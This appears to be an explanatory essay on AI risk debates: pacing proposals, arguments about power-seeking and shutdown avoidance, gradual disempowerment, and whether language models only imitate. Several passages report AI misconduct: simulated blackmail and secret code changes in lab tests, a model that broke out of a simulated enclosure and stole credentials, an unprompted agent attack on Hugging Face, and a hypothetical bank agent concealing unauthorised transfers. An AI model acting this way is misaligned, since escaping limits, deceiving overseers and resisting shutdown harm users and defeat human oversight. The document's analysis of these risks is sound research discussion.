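Amodei published his essay four days later. He wrote that he had been convinced by two developments, which were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese newspaper called the proposal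 an attempt to hold China back.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still considered a halt neither feasible nor desirable, and he thought the right choices could make the risks "very small". His position differs greatly from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. In January he had called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that this caricatured people who were simply more worried than Amodei.

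In a column on delegation and destruction for the magazine *Persuasion*, Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who wrote *The End of History and the Last Man*, said that he had come to appreciate AI's real dangers better as he learned more about what its future might look like. Delegation also worried Dennett, and it matters to the argument for loss of control because a machine does not need to seize authority that people have already given it.

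### Would a capable system want that much power?

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the argument wrongly infers that AI systems will pursue power from the fact that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still decline to take it at others' expense. Even a system that did pursue power might want only a moderate amount. The argument leads to catastrophe only if many intelligent systems would want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.

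Misalignment alone doesn't make a system dangerous, because it comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but he thinks the examples involving tomatoes and keys depend on very simple systems. He put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

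A model's answers to a philosopher's questions are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent during a task. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that in Anthropic's own experiments, leading models have committed simulated blackmail, secretly changed code and assisted fraud. Financial Express describes a model that had trained where it could exploit flaws in its reward, and that later broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials to complete its task. So a model that can explain why something is wrong may do it anyway. These were controlled tests, though, and none of the behaviour came close to an attempt to disempower humanity, so the results weaken Thorstad's reassurance more than his main point.

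Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The leading attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a situation $s$ as

$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ assigns a reward to every situation, $c$ gives the probability of each possible $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward a system could collect starting from situation $s$. The number $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present situation, because power concerns the future, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite. So a system has power to the extent that it could do well whatever its goals turned out to be.

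Turner's team proved that situations with more options have at least as much power under most ways of distributing the rewards. A system that is off has only one option, staying off. Suppose a system can shut down or enter one of two rooms. If being off is worth 3 to it, the best spot in the left room 2, and the best spot in the right room 1, it will shut down. But if someone shuffles the rewards at random, the 3 will usually land somewhere else, and the system will then avoid being off.

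Thorstad raises three difficulties. First, the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and Turner's team only conjecture that a system would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Second, the theorem can be used to support the opposite conclusion. Developers could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can move between for ever but never leave. Dreamland has more options than either room, so by the same theorem most systems should enter it and stay. If they would, developers have an easy safety measure. If a clever system would instead treat Dreamland as much the same as being off, then counting options is a poor guide to what it will do. Third, a real system acts on the rewards it has, so results about shuffled rewards are little evidence of how it will behave.

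These points seem right, so the theorem shouldn't be used to predict catastrophe. But developers train systems to finish long tasks despite obstacles, rather than choosing goals by shuffling rewards, and neither the theorem nor Dreamland can settle whether this training produces a dangerous tendency to seek resources. Thorstad's comparison with people also assumes part of what is in dispute. Most people have no wish to rule the world, because they care about others or find the prospect unappealing, though a few have wanted to. The worry is that training may not give AI systems similar attitudes.

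Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophic power-seeking, which leaves people who expect catastrophe without their main support. The objection matters less to Hubinger and Amodei, whose position requires only a serious possibility that some developer will train one very capable system with badly wrong goals, which Thorstad does not rule out.

### Are the warnings marketing?

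Sceptics often say that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound all-powerful. Quartz read an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". His September essay also came at a convenient time. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown can suit whoever is in front. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the limits would not hurt the leading companies very much. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself either way.

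Marketing explains some of the warnings much better than others. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could embarrass the company that lets them in, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan would make poor advertising. Coxon's warning is even harder to explain as marketing, because he had no Anthropic shares to gain from a higher valuation. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told the news site Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before they own any of their shares. Marketing is also a poor explanation for Fukuyama's warning, since he has no AI model to sell.

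A chief executive's warning is still poor evidence that the danger is real, because he might give it whether or not it is. Coxon's resignation is better evidence, but mainly of what he believes, and people can overrate a technology without wanting to sell it, especially if they have spent their careers on it. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure of the race would do later.

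## The view that the two dangers should not be ranked

Many people who refuse to rank the dangers of imitative AI and superintelligence argue either that both come from the same failure to control AI, or that the harms AI does today could grow into a catastrophe without any superintelligence. Others say that people can worry about two things at once. However, a causal link between two dangers does not settle how to divide money between them. Smoking causes much of the lung cancer that a health service treats, but the service must still divide a fixed budget between helping smokers to quit and treating tumours.

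### Present failures as a rehearsal

Gary Marcus, who warned about Mediocre AI, has argued that people's lack of control over present systems foreshadows a lack of control over later ones. If a company cannot stop its chatbot from inventing legal cases, and no regulator can make the company pay for the damage, neither will be ready for a capable agent.

This argument is convincing about institutions, because inspectors, courts and liability rules take years to build, and a government that has them for chatbots can use them for agents. It is less convincing about engineering, because learning to filter out false statements does not teach a developer to detect a system that behaves well only while people are watching. A method that works on weak systems but fails on strong ones could even make the developer overconfident.

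In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggested a different connection, in which ordinary AI could raise existential risks that people had already identified. For instance, AI that is not very capable could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe if faked messages made a crisis harder to defuse. They chose not to estimate the net effect, which would also depend on how AI might reduce such risks.

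### From many small harms to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence takes over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

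Her method, systems analysis, traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. The effects start to reinforce one another, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. For example, one AI system might make an error, and other systems might treat its output as fact and pass on larger errors of their own.

She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Years of fakes have left people too distrustful to work together to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

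Imitation matters most after the blackout, when governments need people to believe what they say. A society with more trust might survive the same attack. But the scenario still depends on one very large event, a simultaneous attack on three continents. The accumulated damage mainly explains why nobody recovers from it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. She acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of how these harms reinforce one another, and she leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to other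 work. She also says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which may be true but is not a reason to think either of them likely.

### Losing control without a takeover

A society might also lose control while everything seems to be going well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. That need protects people even when nobody intends it to. A state funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy and content. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to.

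According to this argument, companies that let AI make decisions outcompete companies that insist on human approval, so people do less of the work. They then earn less, which gives them less influence as customers. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further automation, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because the systems may be doing exactly what their owners want.

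Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people have little say in what the economy produces but may be richer than ever, so their loss of influence would not be obvious from their bank balances. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

They note that labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. This is evidence against the process being far advanced. A sustained fall would be a warning sign, but would not by itself show that people had lost their other sources of influence.

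Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and argue that people can lose control even if no AI system gains any. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to revise their goals, to notice and respond to what is happening, to have enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and to keep the different parts of an organisation working towards compatible ends. If AI-generated emergency calls swamp an ambulance service, for example, the dispatchers can no longer tell who is ill, so they can't send ambulances to the right places. They have lost control of the service even though the AI that made the calls has not gained any.

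Chin and his co-authors are right that this kind of loss has long been possible, but that shows how broad their definition is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The ambulance service case doesn't meet that definition, because somebody can block the calls. Showing that loss of control has already begun under the broad definition does not show that the event Yudkowsky and Soares fear is any closer.

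Barrett and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight and the AI does nothing to undermine them. A slow decline in human influence could therefore also end in loss of control under the narrower definition, if people could not resume that oversight.

### From fraud to loss of control, link by link

Suppose criminals use AI to send a national benefits office hundreds of thousands of false claims, with forged payslips and cloned voices on the phone. The office cannot check them all, so it buys an AI system to screen them. The system rejects many honest claimants. These claimants also get calls from people posing as the office, and they stop believing anything the office tells them. Politicians lose patience and cut the office's budget, and experienced staff leave. Ten years later, the system decides nearly every claim, and other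 departments have connected their own systems to it. Officials find that it is following rules nobody chose. Switching it off would stop payments to millions of people, and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to deceive people and organisations | Known cases; how common they are is a separate question |
| Institutions respond by giving decisions to AI | Partial: some organisations adopt unreliable tools, but many are slow and cautious |
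| Fakes and errors destroy trust in the institution | Plausible; Kasirzadeh assumes something similar without measuring it |
| A distrusted institution becomes too weak to supervise its AI | Argument only |
| Nobody can take the work back | Argument only, at the scale of a state |

Kasirzadeh has better evidence on surveillance. She cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece, the use of spyware against activists in Poland, and research in Uganda and Zimbabwe on how surveillance makes people censor themselves. This evidence supports the claim that surveillance silences people, which is separate from the claim that fakes create distrust.

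If the first step is certain and each of the other four has a 70 per cent chance, the whole path has about a 24 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but anyone who distrusts the argument for an AI takeover because it has so many steps should be equally wary of this one. The accumulative argument has one advantage, which is that many other paths could lead to a similar result, but this helps less if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

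Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only the feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance that would slow or reverse it. In the benefits story, claimants could sue, staff could strike, and a minister could win votes by bringing back human clerks. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include such reactions, but he overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise to stop the process, and answer that they might not, because pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. Voters could turn to the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would be trying to influence the state too. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička does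 not expect it to be peaceful, and thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off serious social conflict before anyone builds one.

### Does one danger take attention from the other?

Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*, quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, as saying in November that "the focus on existential risk is stealing all the attention". Mollick thinks people obviously should worry about an apocalypse too, but he fears that if they panic about AI killing everyone, they won't be able to talk about anything else. He wants them to discuss how to make AI help workers rather than replace them, and how to use it well in schools and medicine. He does not mention fraud or impersonation in the interview, so people who worry about those also have to compete with his concerns for attention.

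In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published the same year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. They also claim that giving priority to existential risk may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that "the converse is not true".

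Their argument about limited resources does not support the asymmetry. A researcher who spends the year on scam detection can't spend it on alignment, and vice versa. The asymmetry might hold for what people learn, if work on present systems helps with future ones more than work on imagined future systems helps with present ones. For example, Richards and his co-authors say that research on manipulation by today's AI would also help against a manipulative superintelligence. How much it would help depends on how closely later systems resemble present ones.

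*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates three questions that people tend to conflate when they call talk of existential risk a distraction: whether the supposed effect, such as a surge of investment in AI, has happened; whether that talk caused it; and whether it keeps people from dealing with present harms. The paper suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, because it could have caused both the spending and the fear.

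Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether reading about existential risks from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within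 ten years, and how great its impact would be.

These are the reported effects of the existential-risk headlines:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
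| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. The adjustment accounts for the number of effects tested, since enough tests will turn up something by luck. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, and none of the effects on immediate harms was significantly negative.

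The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment only just misses that threshold, and it is what the distraction claim predicts. The third experiment found no such fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. But the third experiment had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the test on the group that made up half of the second experiment's sample. Contrary to the distraction claim, reading about extinction in the first experiment made people slightly more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm. That fits the argument in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one fear about AI tends to increase another, though the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi looked for it again.

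The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weak evidence about attention in public life. The control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page an extinction story may replace one about fraud. Participants also rated the dangers separately, so they could rate both highly, while a minister with enough money for one new inspectorate has to choose. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

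### Money, research and laws

Evidence on institutions is much thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument does not show how often this happens.

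Budgets would be better evidence than opinions, if read correctly. Suppose a funder spends £8 million of a £10 million AI budget on present harms. Alarm about extinction then persuades the government to raise the budget to £30 million, with £12 million for present harms. Their share has halved, from 80 to 40 per cent, but the researchers who study them have £4 million more. To show that the alarm diverted money from present harms, someone would have to show that they would have received more without it. Similarly, a law about extreme risks displaces a law about fraud only if the legislature would otherwise have passed the fraud law.

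Some researchers complain about how research effort is divided. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on what AI systems can do, and that very little of it examines how criminals and other hostile users actually use them. Kulveit's team says that most work on existential risk assumes either deliberate misuse or an abrupt takeover. If both are right, slow harms to institutions get too little attention even from people who study catastrophe. Both claims are informed judgements, but neither is supported by a count of projects or grants.

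### Policies that conflict and policies that do not

The case for a real conflict is stronger for government policy than for government attention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some defences against one danger make the other worse. Requiring a licence to build or release powerful models would leave fewer developers to watch, which helps if superintelligence is coming. But if AI is a normal technology, the licence mainly protects a few large companies from competition and gives them more power over everyone else. Encouraging developers to publish their models spreads power and helps more people defend themselves, but it could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. A compromise between the two policies might fail both to contain dangerous systems and to spread power.

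Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI cautiously and preparing to change course if it develops differently from how they expect. They also doubt that restrictions would work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. If honest companies obeyed a licensing rule and criminals ignored it, the rule would concentrate power without containing the technology.

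The AI Futures Project replies to them that the boldest adopters set the pace and that AI may start improving itself within a few years. If so, there is little time to change course. Restrictions are also easier to lift later than to impose later, because a government can repeal a licensing rule but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Concentrated power can be hard to undo as well, because the companies that benefit from licensing will lobby to keep it. So the choice depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and on whether governments could enforce the restrictions.

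Other measures help whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. If a bank's AI agent moved customers' money without permission and then deleted the record, a report of the incident would help other banks protect their customers and show alignment researchers that a system had concealed what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database currently relies on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover.

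Better reporting may not bring the two sides together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and classed 82 per cent as reaching incompatible conclusions. The speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding suggests that another hundred incidents might not change anyone's forecast. Incident reports would be more persuasive if they tested a disputed causal claim, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations catch unreliable systems before giving them important work.

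Incident reporting would also largely miss gradual disempowerment. If every system does what its owner wants, and people lose influence only because nobody needs their work any more, there may be no incident to report. Governments would have to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking labour's share of income or how many official decisions a person could still overrule.

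## Whether current systems only imitate

People who say that language models can only imitate usually start from pre-training. A model that learns by matching human writing, they reason, can at best write like the people it learned from. Pre-training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\Big]$$

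Here $x$ is a text of $T$ pieces from the training set $D$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to piece $x_t$ (usually a word or part of one), given the pieces before it. The logarithm turns each probability into a penalty. The penalty is zero if the model gave the actual next piece a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. If one writer in ten completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the model with the lowest average penalty gives "Sydney" a probability of 10 per cent.

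### Is predicting a text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that this training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author of the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A model given "8,633" has to find the factors to predict the rest of the line, and with large enough primes no known method can do that in a reasonable time. A scientist writes a results section by copying down what happened in the laboratory, but to predict that section, a model has to predict the experiment's outcome. Yudkowsky also compared the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. To play the part well, she must know which mistakes the character would make, but she need not be prone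 to them herself.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had claimed too much. They pointed out that his argument concerns the training task, whereas his title is about the finished system. A task with no upper limit, such as calculating digits of pi, also does not guarantee anything about the system attempting it. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, on which text prediction includes problems too hard for people, so the fact that humans wrote the training data does not by itself cap what a model can learn. This narrower claim seems right. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that the human brain also predicts its next sensory input, and few people conclude from this that humans understand nothing.

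### How a copy can beat the originals

A chess experiment shows that a model trained only to copy people can outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on records of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

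The improvement came from a setting called temperature. Normally a model picks its next move at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely move even more likely, and near zero the model nearly always picks it. Suppose that in some position players choose the right move 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong moves 20 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and samples from them is also right 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move is right every time. This is like taking a vote among the players, in which the right move wins because the mistakes are split over three moves.

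Voting fails when more players make the same mistake than find the right move. If 30 per cent of players find the right move and 40 per cent make the same tempting blunder, a model that samples from their moves is right 30 per cent of the time, while a model that takes the most common move is always wrong. Voting also gains little when players mostly agree already. This may be why the third model got no better than the players it copied, since Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of their stronger group. Voting also can't produce a move that nobody plays, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert.

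Reinforcement learning can get past that limit, because it rewards what works whether or not anyone has done it before. If a model tries a strange move once in ten thousand games and wins with it, training makes the move more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person.

It is less clear how much of this happens in language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared "thinking" models, which developers trained by reinforcement to write out long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. On one set of mathematics problems, the ordinary versions found about as many right answers when they could use the same amount of computation on repeated attempts. This suggests the extra training mostly made the models better at producing answers they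 could already reach by luck. The thinking versions did better on two harder competitions, but Shojaee and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models reasoned better or because fewer of the answers had leaked into the training data.

### What researchers find inside the models

Test scores cannot distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that has memorised something similar, so some researchers study what happens inside the model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of every piece from the model's internal activity, although it had never received a picture of the board. When they altered that internal record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which it would not do if it had only learned which moves tend to follow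 others.

Othello has only a small board and a few rules, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". So in this case the model combined two facts rather than simply recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. The researchers also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, it often selected the rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it.

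A commenter on Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, noticed that the same planning also explains a case where the model's written reasoning was misleading. In one mathematics example, the model chose the final number first and then wrote steps leading to it that looked like a calculation. This gives some support to each side, because the model had a real internal process but its written explanation misrepresented that process.

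In some theories of the brain, a small part of its activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's models by measuring how much each piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they concluded that a privileged set of concepts plays the same role as that small part of brain activity. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) took up the separate question of whether such a workspace is conscious.

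Anthropic has an interest in making its models look sophisticated, and finding a clear mechanism in a few selected cases doesn't show that the model works this way in general. But researchers have changed a representation and gotten the predicted new answer, which is strong evidence that these models at least sometimes use internal representations of what they are writing about.

### Problems with no published answer

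The most direct way to test for copying is to set problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes such a test, which the research institute Epoch AI built from problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

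Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample and proved another, each for less than $250. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with bigger budgets, which brought its total to five problems at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved one of the original two in all six attempts, so that success was not luck.

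A success rate of 3 per cent is low, but it understates Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The two verified solutions are also better evidence on imitation than the 66 failures, because there were no existing solutions to copy. Astra may well have combined techniques from papers it had read, as mathematicians do.

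OpenAI's announcements are harder to assess. On 1 August it said that Astra, then unreleased, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company admitted failing on other major problems but did not say how many, or how much human guidance the model received. In October OpenAI released over 700 more proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by the end of that month people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through this release.

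When OpenAI supplies a Lean proof, anyone can verify the theorem without trusting the company. But a valid proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a mathematician guided the model. So the release is good evidence that AI contributed to new mathematics, but we can't infer much from it about how often a model succeeds alone. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

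### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Sceptics reply that a model can give brilliant answers while lacking understanding in a way that no human who gave those answers would. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so examiners can choose a few questions that nobody with a common misconception would get right. If a model misunderstands in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

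"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, though, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. In one case GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not. The models also got about 28 per cent of the yes-or-no questions on recognising examples wrong. The paper reports this as a 55 per cent failure rate because it doubles the error rate, so that random guessing counts as 100 per cent failure.

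Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which weakens their comparison between models and people. Many students can define iambic pentameter but still write lines that don't scan, and economics students who can define a Nash equilibrium sometimes fail to find one. GPT-4o's mistake still looks odd, since few people would explain a rhyme scheme and then miss it in a single line. All seven models are also old by now.

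Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, looked for a similar gap in twelve newer models. They asked for engineering calculations on steel beams and spinning disks, including some impossible designs in which the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 valid beams and calculated the limits accurately when asked for them separately. But it rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams and marked the other 19 "solved", even though it stated in some replies that the load exceeded the limit. When the researchers asked only whether each design in a new set was feasible, it rejected every impossible one.

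So Opus 5 could tell that a beam would collapse, but often failed to act on it when asked for a set of numbers. The format probably made this more likely, because one label had to cover all four quantities requested for each beam, and three of them were still valid. The newest models mostly avoided the mistake. Across beams and disks in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a valid one. This was a narrow test in one subject, but better models should not have closed this gap if such gaps were an unavoidable result of learning from text.

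Other gaps have not fully closed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could often say what a person in a story knew but still fail to use it when reasoning about that person. The researchers recovered some of the lost performance, in some cases without retraining, so the models had some ability they were not using. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes leading models that can recite a fact in the style of a Wikipedia article but not in answer to a question. People also remember things in one setting and forget them in another, but seldom so systematically.

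### Long puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues' main experiment used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. The thinking models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero as the number rose. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

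The natural reading is that the models had never grasped the method. But a small error rate also produces a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, it completes $m$ moves with probability $p^m$, which is the calculation behind *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025):

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
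|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Real models don't have a constant error rate and sometimes correct themselves, but the table shows why a model's performance can collapse even when it understands the puzzle. It also shows why telling the model the method might not help if the model struggles to carry it out.

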